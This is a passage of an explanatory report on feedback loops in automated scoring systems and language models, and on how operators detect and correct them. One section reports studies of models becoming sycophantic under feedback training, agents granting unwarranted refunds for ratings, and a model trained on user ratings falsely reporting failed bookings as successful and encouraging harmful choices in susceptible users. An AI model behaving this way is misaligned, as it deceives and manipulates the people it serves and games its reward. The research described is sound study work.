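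A system that acts on scores automatically can still avoid a runaway loop. If software sent out every patrol but the model learned only from burglaries that victims reported, no officer's decision would become a label. Automating the decision also removes the human reviewer's prejudices. In the control group of Grimon and Mills's trial, staff investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children with similar risk factors, and access to the score reduced investigations of Black children with low scores.

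The other difference is speed. At 12 minutes a case, a team like Douglas County's would need 200 hours to discuss 1,000 reports, and someone might notice a pattern of odd scores in that time. Software could act on all 1,000 overnight and add the results to the training data before anyone read a file.

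## Do language models that learn from their users drift in the same way?

Language models can drift through their own use, but in experiments the result has depended heavily on how they learn. Habits mostly persisted or faded when a model learned by copying its own earlier output, but some grew much stronger when repeated training rewarded the model for answers that people supposedly preferred.

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Developers then train it further to give useful answers, a stage called post-training. Its use can influence later behaviour in several ways. Developers can reward the model for the kinds of answers that users rated with a thumbs-up. In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same question, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the preferred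 one. Memory features save notes from earlier conversations or tasks and show them to the model again, which changes its behaviour without retraining. Much of what models write also ends up online, where developers collect text to train the next model.

Language models that learn from their users have the same learning problem as risk-scoring systems, though they rarely produce risk scores. A user's approval is a proxy label for correctness, because people can like a wrong answer.

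### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or praise users when the facts don't justify it.

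During this part of its training, the model writes answers, each answer gets scores from several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to write answers with high scores. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users rate them 5 and 9. The honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6 if the users' ratings count for 20% of the total, but the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8 if they count for 40%.

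OpenAI gave no such figures. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so it isn't clear how much of the problem came from the ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published earlier the same week, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to launch it. But the trial, like the new reward signal, relied on what users liked. If people tend to reward flattery, a flattering model will do well on both.

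By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The case shows a harmful association between approval and quality in a product that hundreds of millions of people used, but it doesn't show a runaway loop. People's ratings of ChatGPT's answers helped train the update, which is one cycle of the loop. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and neither account describes a later model that learned from ratings of its flattering answers.

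### How approval becomes agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training pushes a model towards agreement. The direction depends on whether agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than other answers. If a model agrees with a user's false belief in a share p of its answers, the initial change in that share is proportional to

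p × (1 − p) × (average reward when it agrees − average reward when it doesn't).

A small but consistent difference in reward is therefore enough to start a drift. Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that such differences were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered.

Real preferences favour agreement less than this might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of human comparisons. In one, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact.

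The exceptions depended on who was judging. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in votes from visitors to a public website, but −2.3 points in judgments from people recruited from five countries to study differences in values. A developer could therefore train a more or less sycophantic model by collecting preferences from different people, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these data.

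They did train versions of a small model on ratings from automated judges, which many developers now use in place of people. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, one judge favoured the value and another favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, models whose judges favoured the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of answers, compared with 36.9% for models whose judges favoured the opposites. The gap had been 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. But the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. When they picked 20 values at random, favouring some increased sycophancy and favouring others reduced it.

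Language models show some sycophancy before anyone gives them feedback. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families. Even versions without any post-training went along with a false claim in the question. Post-training seems to add a tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects. This tendency was largely absent from the earlier versions and present in all the later ones.

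### Training on text that models wrote

The best-known worry about models learning from other models' text is model collapse. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes it as a slow decline over generations, in which models lose the rare content in the original human data. Suppose 1% of texts mention a certain custom, and each new model learns from only 100 texts written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 mentions the custom, in which case the next model cannot learn it. In the urn model with disappearing balls, a colour could vanish for good in the same way. The usual remedy is to keep some human text in every round of training.

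Collapse reduces variety, whereas the fear about drift is that one trait gets stronger. Wang and colleagues had also reported in 2025 that a political bias grew when the small model GPT-2 trained repeatedly on political articles it had written. In 2024, Ren and colleagues had proved that initial biases grow with repeated training in an idealised model.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested the idea on newer and larger models. ("Idempotent" means that doing something again changes nothing.) They gave models one of seven traits:

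- mystical bliss
- superstitious faith in luck
- hopelessness
- sycophancy
- contempt for humanity
- pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA
- "misalignment", in this case a habit of giving reckless financial advice

In the basic experiment, Roe and colleagues trained a model on a few examples of a trait and had it answer questions from people seeking advice. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, had it write new ones, and repeated the process. Another language model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, using 12 test questions. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

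| Training method | What happens in each cycle | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | A fresh copy of the original model imitates the last model's answers | The trait persists or fades |
| Documents | A fresh copy imitates documents that the last model wrote | The trait persists or fades; 12 of 270 trials amplified it |
| Preferences, continued | The last model learns to prefer its own answers to the original model's | The trait often grows |
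| Preferences, restarted | Same preferences, but training starts from the original model | Little or no growth after the start |

Traits rarely grew under the first two methods, and when they did, a small change in the amount of data could stop the growth. Faith in luck grew when the first model learned from 24 examples and each later model from 30 or 40 answers. With 26 examples instead of 24, the trait had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. More data made traits last longer but didn't make them grow, and in one test bliss held steady for 20 cycles.

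Roe and colleagues also repeated chat experiments, mostly ones in which a trait had grown. When they kept the first trained model and changed only the later random choices, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the first model, the trait grew in one of 170 runs.

Most models with an amplified trait also became less coherent. One ended up writing little except emojis, which would be easy to notice in a product. Sycophancy was more worrying because some models stayed fluent while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication.

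These results make sense if imitation only copies a trait, with some loss. In the recursion used earlier for risk scores, this means a stable signal of zero and a feedback strength of about 1 or less, so the trait persists or fades. The results also fit the bound on bias in models that label their own training data, by which faithful copying adds little bias.

### Preferences that add up

The third method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of answers, making it more likely to write the chosen one and less likely to write the rejected one. In each cycle, Roe and colleagues trained the latest model further, using its own answers as the chosen ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. This setup represents a company that keeps updating a model for users who always prefer the newest version.

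Faith in luck and bliss then grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The models scored fairly well for coherence, although their sentences became much shorter. When each cycle started from the original model instead, the traits mostly stopped growing. The one exception used a large dataset and a learning rate that never decreased, and the growth there ended after the second cycle.

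How far a model drifts can depend on which model each round of preference training starts from. In a simplified example, a model shows a trait in 30% of its answers (odds of 3 to 7), and each round multiplies the odds by 1.5. If each round starts from the previous round's model, the share rises to 39%, 49% and 59%, and reaches 76% after five rounds, but if each round starts from the original model, the share is 39% every time.

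Roe and colleagues found no amplification when they kept training one model on its own documents without restarting. But the traits grew when continued training was combined with a preference that always pointed the same way.

The experiments assumed that preference and involved no users. Real users may stop liking a trait once it becomes extreme. For example, user feedback was one of the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the GPT-4o update. The experiments also used small datasets and only two families of models, so companies' much larger training runs could behave differently.

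### What memory adds

A model can also become more agreeable without retraining. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message in which that user made a questionable claim. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Each test covered only one answer, so the results don't show whether agreement would keep growing as a model stored more about the user.

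The risk may be greater for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, often using tools such as a web browser. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models became more sycophantic when they received feedback and reconsidered their work during a task than when they answered once. More capable models sometimes drifted further.

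Some agents also keep lessons from one task to the next. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied "misevolution", in which such agents change in harmful ways while trying to improve themselves. Their clearest example of a feedback loop is a customer-service agent that saved its past actions and the ratings it received. Over 100 rounds with simulated customers, the agent's safety was stable until it suddenly collapsed at round 60. Shortly before the collapse, the logs recorded the agent granting an unreasonable refund request and receiving a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

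This is the same kind of loop as in a risk score that learns from its own use. But unlike the slow climb in the urn model, this change took only one memorable case.

Shao and colleagues also wrote histories for 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a simple tactic had usually earned good feedback. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without these histories, but they did so in 71.8% of cases on average when given them. One medical agent, whose history favoured reassurance, suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the test shows how models respond to a misleading memory but not how often they would build one up themselves.

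In a second experiment, a coding agent worked through ordinary software repairs for three rounds and wrote its own notes on useful strategies. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had any notes, and 54.4% with them. The underlying model did not change, and the repairs had nothing to do with harmful code.

Shao and colleagues found other ways in which self-improvement made agents less safe:

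- **Retraining on their own exercises.** Models that set themselves coding problems and learned from solving them gradually became less safe over 200 training steps, although the exercises contained nothing explicitly harmful.
- **Reorganising their work.** A program improved an agent's procedure for writing code over 20 rounds. The final version wrote three answers and combined them, often favouring the most detailed. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.
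- **Making tools.** Agents built on eight models wrote small programs for one task and reused them in another, with unsafe results in 65.5% of cases on average. This measures poor security rather than drift, because there was no earlier, safer version for comparison.

In the first two cases, the agents got worse over time because they lost caution as a side effect of improving at one thing. Neither case involved a self-confirming false belief.

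### A toxicity score that grades its own influence

Language models also depend on an older kind of risk score. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered a free program called Perspective API since 2017. It scores short texts from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language likely to make people leave a discussion. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw is closing it on 31 December 2026.

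*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 research papers that used or studied the Perspective API. In 29 of them, researchers used its scores to filter text before training a language model, and in 61 they used the scores to evaluate language models. Some projects also used the scores as training labels for new toxicity classifiers, then tested those classifiers against Perspective.

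This matters because Perspective too often flags African-American English, LGBTQ+ content and reclaimed slurs as toxic. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Filtering training text with Perspective therefore removes more of these communities' harmless writing than of other people's, and grading the model with the same tool can't reveal the loss.

This loss can be mistaken for an improvement. Suppose Perspective wrongly flags 20% of harmless texts in one dialect and 5% of other harmless texts. If a model writes 10% of its output in that dialect, 6.5% of its harmless output will be flagged. If filtering the training text halves the model's use of the dialect, the figure falls to about 5.8%. The model appears less toxic, although it never wrote anything toxic and has become worse at the dialect.

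Hartmann and colleagues call this amplification, but they acknowledge that their evidence for a self-reinforcing loop is qualitative. Nobody measured the bias growing from one generation of models to the next. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that the scorer's mistakes persist because the people who might catch them use the same scorer as their standard.

Perspective's scores have also changed simply because Jigsaw retrained it, without numbering the versions. Pozzobon and colleagues found in 2023 that when they rescored a standard set of prompts with a newer version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring the same answers from 37 language models also changed the models' ranking on a toxicity test.

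### When a system gains by changing its own evidence

In most of the loops described so far, training does not reward the model for the changes it causes. The welfare agency trains its model to fit last year's records, not to make next year's fraud easier to predict. A different kind of loop can arise if training rewards a system for the results of changing its own data.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when this happens. In their terms, an incentive is present if changing the data would improve the system's measured performance. It is hidden if the system learns as though the opportunity didn't exist, and revealed if the system would learn to exploit it given enough training. A seemingly harmless change to the training method can reveal a hidden incentive.

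They built two small test environments. In one, a program guesses two random numbers each turn. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess. But guessing more than 0.5 for the first number fixes the second at zero on the next turn. If both numbers have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per turn. Always guessing slightly above 0.5 for the first number raises its error to about 1.25 but makes the second perfectly predictable, so the total falls to about 1.25. The program does better by making the second number easier to predict, as with the steering described earlier for performative prediction.

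In the other test, the program plays a game against its past self. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next turn. The researchers set the program to count only the current turn, so it should never cooperate.

Ordinary training methods almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often failed, even though their stated goal had not changed. Copies that had earlier scored lower because they changed their environment were now benefiting from the change, so they scored well and were duplicated. One simple method also failed the game in three of five runs without population-based training, because it wrongly attributed the benefits of its earlier cooperation to cooperating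 now.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service in which readers grew more interested in topics they saw and gradually left if they disliked the top story. Even the ordinary program changed its audience, because the simulation made that unavoidable. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, and the mix of readers and their interests changed faster. An observer couldn't have told from a change in the audience alone whether the program had an incentive to cause it.

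Training language models on user feedback can create a similar incentive, because a user's feelings and choices affect the rating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost all the situations they tested.

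Within a few rounds, the model had learned harmful ways to get better ratings. When a booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about the error, the model told them that the booking had succeeded. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the risks. The simulated users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and gave better ratings later in the conversation. In the second case, the model got better ratings by changing the users who rated it, which is the incentive Krueger and colleagues had described.

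The model also learned to treat users differently. In conversations resembling therapy, the researchers made only 2% of users susceptible, meaning that they rewarded the model for encouraging harmful wishes. It learned to encourage those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. An example with invented approval rates shows why training would favour this:

| Policy | Approval from ordinary users (98%) | Approval from susceptible users (2%) | Average approval |
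|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 90% | 30% | 88.8% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement only for susceptible users | 90% | 90% | 90.0% |

The targeted policy wins by 1.2 percentage points, so a company watching average satisfaction would see only a slight improvement. Standard tests could miss the problem too. In the experiment with 2% susceptible users, the model's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training.

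The simulated users are the study's main weakness. Williams and colleagues designed them to rate harmful behaviour highly, and describe the smoking scenario as unrealistic. The experiments show that a model can learn during training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many real people would respond this way. The GPT-4o update shows that real users' ratings can reward flattery, but OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence that the model had learned to change its users or to single out vulnerable ones.

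The distinction affects how an operator can fix a loop. In the welfare example, leaving unchecked claims out of the data removed the error, and nothing in the system rewarded bringing it back. Williams and colleagues similarly used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the false claims that bookings had succeeded. But users still gave low ratings when told about errors, and the model learned to talk them out of booking instead.

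## How can an operator tell that a score is rising because of its own use?

Operators can't identify a feedback loop from a rising score alone. A fraud score may also rise because more claimants are committing fraud, or because of an outside change in the data, such as a new rule about what inspectors record as fraud.

### Why ordinary monitoring misses a loop

The usual way to monitor a model is to compare its predictions with outcomes as they arrive. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) proposes doing this continuously in medicine, and acknowledges that a model can alter the data on which hospitals test it. In a feedback loop, the test labels come from the same decisions as the training labels. If welfare staff record fraud whenever the score is high, the score will predict recorded fraud very well, whether or not the fraud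 was real.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested standard alarms on simulated loops in which predictions made similar cases more common. An alarm triggered by a rising error rate missed the loop in every test, because feedback in these simulations could make the model more accurate. Another alarm detected all but the weakest loops when paired with a simple threshold model, but it can't distinguish a loop from any other change.

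Self-cancelling loops, by contrast, make a useful model look unreliable. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated several ways to monitor a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. A monitor that ignored the effect of follow-up care was sometimes the fastest to detect a real decline in the model's performance and sometimes among the slowest.

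### False positives and AUC

AUC can stay flat while a feedback loop does damage. In the simulations by Adam and colleagues, it did so while the false positive rate, measured on clean records, kept climbing. On contaminated records, AUC can even improve. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, all 180 false alarms led to deaths. Suppose the model also flagged 70 of the 100 patients who would have died anyway. As a yes-or-no score, the flag has an AUC of 0.75 when measured against what would have happened under normal care, but 0.95 when measured against the records, which show 280 deaths, 250 of them flagged.

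The false positive rate in those records is zero, so watching it helps only if the operator calculates it from outcomes the model didn't influence.

Adam and colleagues suggest a quick test that uses the contaminated records to check whether the model had flagged a much larger share of recorded bad outcomes after deployment than before. Here, that share rises from 70% to 89%. In their simulation of a model trained on 1,000 records, 20 new records were enough to reveal the loop when the initial false positive rate was 20%, but it took 440 when the rate was 5%. Those figures assume that every false alarm is recorded as a bad outcome. The share could also jump because the model had become better at spotting real cases.

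### A source the system doesn't touch

An operator can also compare the records with a source that doesn't depend on the agency's decisions. A victim survey, for example, asks people whether they have been burgled, including those who never told the police. Suppose recorded burglaries in a district rise from 100 to 150 a year while the survey estimate stays at 200. The police are then recording 75% of burglaries instead of 50%, while the number of burglaries hasn't changed.

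The comparison doesn't show why they record more. Extra patrols could explain it, but so could a new website for reporting crime. Surveys also tend to be too small to give a reliable figure for one neighbourhood, and few people would admit benefit fraud to an interviewer. The system can also affect the survey estimate, which will fall if patrols deter burglars.

### How large a random audit group has to be

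A random audit group gives the operator outcomes for the very people the model scores. Suppose an agency checks 200 randomly chosen claimants in each of two groups, whose true fraud rates are 5% and 10%. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

√(0.05 × 0.95/200 + 0.10 × 0.90/200) = 0.026.

The true difference of 0.05 is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 that researchers usually require. The audit therefore has slightly less than an even chance of detecting the difference, even though one group has twice as much fraud as the other.

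| True rates | Chance that 200 checks per group reveal the difference | Checks per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 92% | 140 |
| 5% and 10% | 48% | 430 |
| 5% and 7% | 13% | 2,200 |
| 5% and 6% | 7% | 8,200 |

The same figures apply when comparing one group in two different years. They are discouraging for an agency that, like the invented one, can make only 500 checks in total. An agency that repeats the test every year also has to allow for false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, ten independent yearly tests have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm when nothing has changed.

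Small audits also take a long time to reveal a rise in errors. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) simulated a model that sorted users' requests and was meant to be right in at least 95% of the cases it decided alone. The system audited 5% of those cases, or about 25 in every batch of 500 requests. If the error rate rises from 5% to 11%, 25 checks will find an average of 2.75 errors instead of 1.25, which is hard to distinguish from chance. In two tests where a change made the model worse, the system typically started its first retraining 1,924 requests after the change in one test and 2,792 in the other.

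The inspectors shouldn't see anyone's score, since they might look harder at people with high scores. The definition of fraud has to stay the same from year to year. To compare groups, the agency should check about the same number of people in each, even if one group is much smaller.

An audit of this kind measures the real rate under the current system, but not what the rate would have been without the score. To measure that, an operator needs a holdout group of people chosen at random whose scores staff never see. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) compares this group to the control group in a clinical trial, since any difference in outcomes between the holdout group and everyone else is an effect of using the score.

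*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) stresses that a hospital has to create the holdout group deliberately. Patients who were scored but not treated can't serve as this group, because their doctors saw the score before deciding. The paper's example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women in the holdout group would get ordinary care without the score, so some would miss out on aspirin. But if the group were too small, the next model would be inaccurate for everyone. The paper proves that, under simplifying assumptions, the total harm from these two problems need grow no faster than the two-thirds power of the population. With eight times as many patients, the total would be about four times as high, or half as much per patient.

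Randomly assigning follow-up doesn't always speed up detection. Feng and colleagues compared leaving follow-up decisions to doctors with partly randomising them. Randomising revealed worsening predictions sooner for patients with follow-up, who were otherwise scarce, but later for patients without it.

### An old model in the background

An operator can also keep running an earlier version of the model on new cases, without anyone acting on its scores. If both the old and new versions give higher scores than before, the facts in the files have changed. If only the new version does, retraining has changed how the model scores the same facts.

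Neither result identifies the cause. If fraud becomes more common among people whose files look the same as before, only the new model's scores will rise, and that rise will be correct. An old model that treats earlier checks as a sign of risk will give rising scores because of the agency's own decisions. Comparing the two models on audited cases is more useful. If the new model predicts those cases less accurately than the old one, the new training labels are a likely cause.

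### Estimating the feedback strength

Hardt shows how to calculate the feedback strength from three successive models. In the lending example, group B's score went from 0.10 to 0.18 and then to 0.244, so it rose by 0.08 and then by 0.064. Each rise is the previous one multiplied by the feedback strength, because the stable signal is the same in every round and drops out when one score is subtracted from the next. The strength is therefore 0.064/0.08, or 0.8. The stable signal is 0.18 − 0.8 × 0.10, or 0.10. (If the lender had penalised high scores during training, the ratio would need correcting for the penalty.)

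This needs no experiment and no audit, but it fails if the world is also changing. The rule then becomes

next rise = strength × last rise + change in the stable signal.

If there is no feedback and a recession pushes the true default rate from 10% to 18% and then to 24.4%, the scores are the same as before and the estimate is still 0.8, although the real strength of the feedback is zero. Hardt points out that successive scores can't isolate the feedback in such cases without further assumptions.

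The estimate is also sensitive to chance errors in the data. A middle score of 0.19 instead of 0.18 would have given 0.6, and a middle score of 0.17 would have given 1.06, which would wrongly suggest a runaway loop.

Randomisation separates the effect of using the scores from changes in the outside world. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposes adding a little random noise to the scores before anyone uses them, then checking whether the noise affects later predictions. Suppose a lender adds two points to half the scores, chosen at random, and subtracts two from the rest. With a feedback strength of 0.8, default will later be 3.2 percentage points more common in the half with the raised scores. A recession that increased defaults equally in both halves would not change that difference.

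The standard error of the estimate is roughly the standard deviation of the later results divided by the product of the standard deviation of the noise and the square root of the number of people. For 10,000 borrowers with a default rate of about 18%, noise with a standard deviation of two points gives a standard error of 0.19. Five points would reduce it to 0.08, but more borrowers would then pay a higher or lower interest rate by chance.

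Wager and colleagues tested the method on about 50,000 records from a search engine's classifier, with artificial feedback added. The method recovered the general shape of that feedback, which shows that it can work but not that the search engine had a loop. They also kept the model fixed. When an operator retrains the model, a false label for one person can raise the scores of everyone with a similar file, including people whose scores the lottery lowered. Comparing recorded outcomes, as in the lending example, partly avoids this problem.

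Gower-Winter and colleagues go further and replace some predictions altogether. Their method labels cases according to a fixed pattern, swaps the labels after a set number of cases, and tests whether each kind of case becomes more common where the pattern predicts it. It gave false alarms in up to 20% of runs without a loop. It also struggled when an ordinary model handled some of the cases and the loop had settled, because a settled loop no longer changes the data. It failed completely on credit-card records in which only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent. The researchers acknowledge that the method requires deliberately misclassifying some cases, which would be hard to defend in intensive care or child protection.

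### When drift justifies retraining

Much recent research studies when a change in the data is large enough to justify retraining. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining triggered by two kinds of automatic alarm, in 3,933 simulated runs. For models that stay frozen between retrainings, the schedule did better after both sudden and gradual changes, with accuracy about 9 to 16 percentage points higher on artificial data. One alarm used most of its allotted retrainings on random noise before anything had changed, and the other missed gradual changes. Alarms did better only when conditions kept switching between two states.

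Other triggers have had mixed results. *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) tested a trigger based on a measure of how the data were shifting. On artificial data, it nearly matched daily retraining with 15% as many retrainings, but on heart tracings it could respond too weakly or too late. Brom and Weigang's system avoided retraining when a change was harmless. When a change was harmful, resetting the threshold after every batch worked better than any of the retraining methods, though 21% to 37% of later batches still fell short of the promised accuracy.

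*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) recommends weighing the cost of retraining against the forecast decline in performance. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) recommends retraining when the probability of a real shift exceeds the cost of retraining needlessly divided by the cost of leaving a shift uncorrected. If those costs are 10 and 100, the threshold is 10%.

The rule depends on retraining to repair the model, which it may not do if the model's own use caused the shift. The rule should therefore use the probability of an outside shift that the new data record correctly. Dasari's simulations also supply the true outcome after every prediction, but the invented welfare agency never learns the true outcome for claims it doesn't check. Even when the shift comes from outside, *Partially Performative Prediction* finds that retraining on the latest data keeps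 up with mild changes but not with unpredictable ones.

### One rising score, three diagnoses

Suppose a welfare agency's last three yearly models gave group B average scores of 10%, 18% and 24.4%. Real fraud may have increased, a new rule phased in over the same period may have required staff to record late forms as fraud, or staff may have started to treat honest mistakes as fraud when the score is high. The table uses invented numbers for the first and last years to show what each check would find.

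| Check | Real fraud has increased | New recording rule | Staff follow the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback strength from three models | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fraud in a random audit with a fixed definition | 10% → 24% | 10% → 10% | 10% → 10% |
| Honest claimants flagged, according to the audit | 20% → 27% | 20% → 36% | 20% → 36% |
| Undeclared earnings in tax records | Rise | No change | No change |
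| Average score from an old model | 10% → 15% | 10% → 10% | 10% → 10% |
| Recorded fraud when staff can't see scores | 10% → 24% | 10% → 24% | 10% → 10% |
| Feedback strength from random noise | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The estimate from three models is the same in every column because it uses only the scores. The audit shows whether fraud has increased, and 200 checks a year would be more than enough to detect a change this large. It can't distinguish the effect of the new rule from the influence of the score; that requires a holdout group or random noise. The false positive rate rises in all three cases, so a rise warns of a problem but doesn't identify its cause. The old model's scores rise in the first column because the example assumes that more claimants now have irregular earnings, which that model counts as a risk. They stay flat in the last column only if the files leave out earlier investigations.

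Causes can also overlap. Suppose fraud rises from 10% to 12% in the audit, while recorded fraud rises to 14% in the holdout group and to 24.4% among everyone else. Real fraud then accounts for about two points of the increase among everyone else, the new rule for another two, and the use of the score for the remaining 10.4. The agency would need about 3,800 audits a year to have a good chance of confirming the two-point rise in real fraud.

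To find out whether its high interest rates are causing defaults, the lender could offer a random group of borrowers the same low rate whatever their score. If defaults in that group stay at 10%, the higher rates caused the increase. An audit can't show this, because the defaults are real either way.

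## What stops the escalation, and at what cost?

An operator who finds a feedback loop can correct the records, change who gets checked or treated, have the model predict something different, or stop retraining it. Researchers have tested most of these remedies only in simulations, and each one reduces accuracy, costs money or withholds help from people who could use it.

### Discounting what the system went looking for

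The filter that Ensign and colleagues propose for police records corrects for the extra crime officers record in an area because they visit it more. Suppose officers make 900 visits to area A and 100 to area B, and find a crime on 10% of visits in both. They record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The filter discards each record with a probability equal to its area's share of the visits, so it drops 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B. That leaves nine from each area, and the next model correctly rates the two areas as equal.

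Dividing each area's discoveries by its share of the visits, as in the earlier example of logged patrols, also makes the areas equal, without discarding any discoveries. Survey statisticians have used this method, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, since 1952 for samples in which some people were more likely to be picked than others. It also corrects the first round of the welfare example. The agency checked one claim in ten in group A and four in ten in group B, so each fraud found in A counts as 10 and each one in B as 2.5. The 5 frauds found in A and the 20 found in B then each give an estimate of 50, the true number in each group.

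In the urn simulations, the filter moved patrols towards the correct shares, whether the data contained only officers' discoveries or residents' reports as well. The reports need no filter because they don't depend on where officers go. The filter changes only the data that enter the program, so a police force could use it with commercial software that it can't alter. With the filter, the forecasts from PredPol's algorithm fluctuated around the correct shares, but Ensign and colleagues describe the process as still quite noisy.

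The filter removes the bias but adds some noise. In the example, it keeps only 18 of the 100 records, and an estimate of A's share of the crime would typically be off by about 11 percentage points. Weighting also removes the bias, and it keeps all the records, which reduces the typical error to about 8 points. That is still large because B's figure rests on ten discoveries that each count ten times. Neither correction can replace information that the patrols didn't collect. If officers had split their visits equally, the typical error would have been about 5 points.

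This gets worse as patrols become more concentrated. With 990 visits to A and 10 to B, the filter leaves about two records per 1,000 visits, so a mistaken forecast takes a very long time to correct. The ten visits to B also have a 35% chance of turning up nothing. If nobody visits B, there are no records from it to weight. The welfare agency had the same problem in its second round, when it sent all 500 checks to group B and so had no new records from anyone else. Ensign and colleagues expect their method to work for more than two areas, but warn that the much smaller probabilities might cause technical difficulties.

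Both corrections also assume that officers notice crime equally well everywhere. Suppose A and B have the same amount of crime, but officers find it on 10% of visits to B and only 5% of visits to A, perhaps because they stop more people in B. After the correction, B still looks twice as risky as A. The score stops rising, but it still reflects a harmful association, and a stable score may attract less scrutiny than a rising one. The operator also has to know how often officers visited each area, and the jurisdiction Jabri studied did not record this.

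### Checking some people by lot

The random audit group described earlier can supply training data as well as detect a loop. The main drawback is missed cases. Suppose the welfare agency's targeted checks find fraud 15% of the time and random ones 5%. If the agency assigns 50 of its 500 yearly checks at random, it will find about 70 frauds a year instead of 75.

Fifty random checks a year are too few to train a model on, but the lottery also gives every claimant some chance of a check, which the weighting method requires. With 2,000 claimants, that chance is at least 2.5%, so no discovered fraud needs a weight above 40. The agency can then learn from its targeted checks as well, although a single fraud with a weight of 40 will make the estimates unstable.

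About 47 of the 50 people picked at random will be honest, and they will have to produce their bank statements despite having given no cause for suspicion. This burden at least falls on both groups alike, whereas under the unfiltered model it fell entirely on group B.

### Withholding the score from some patients

Hospitals can rarely assign treatment at random. Developers can instead retrain the model only on data from a holdout group, which is a randomly chosen set of patients whose doctors never see the score.

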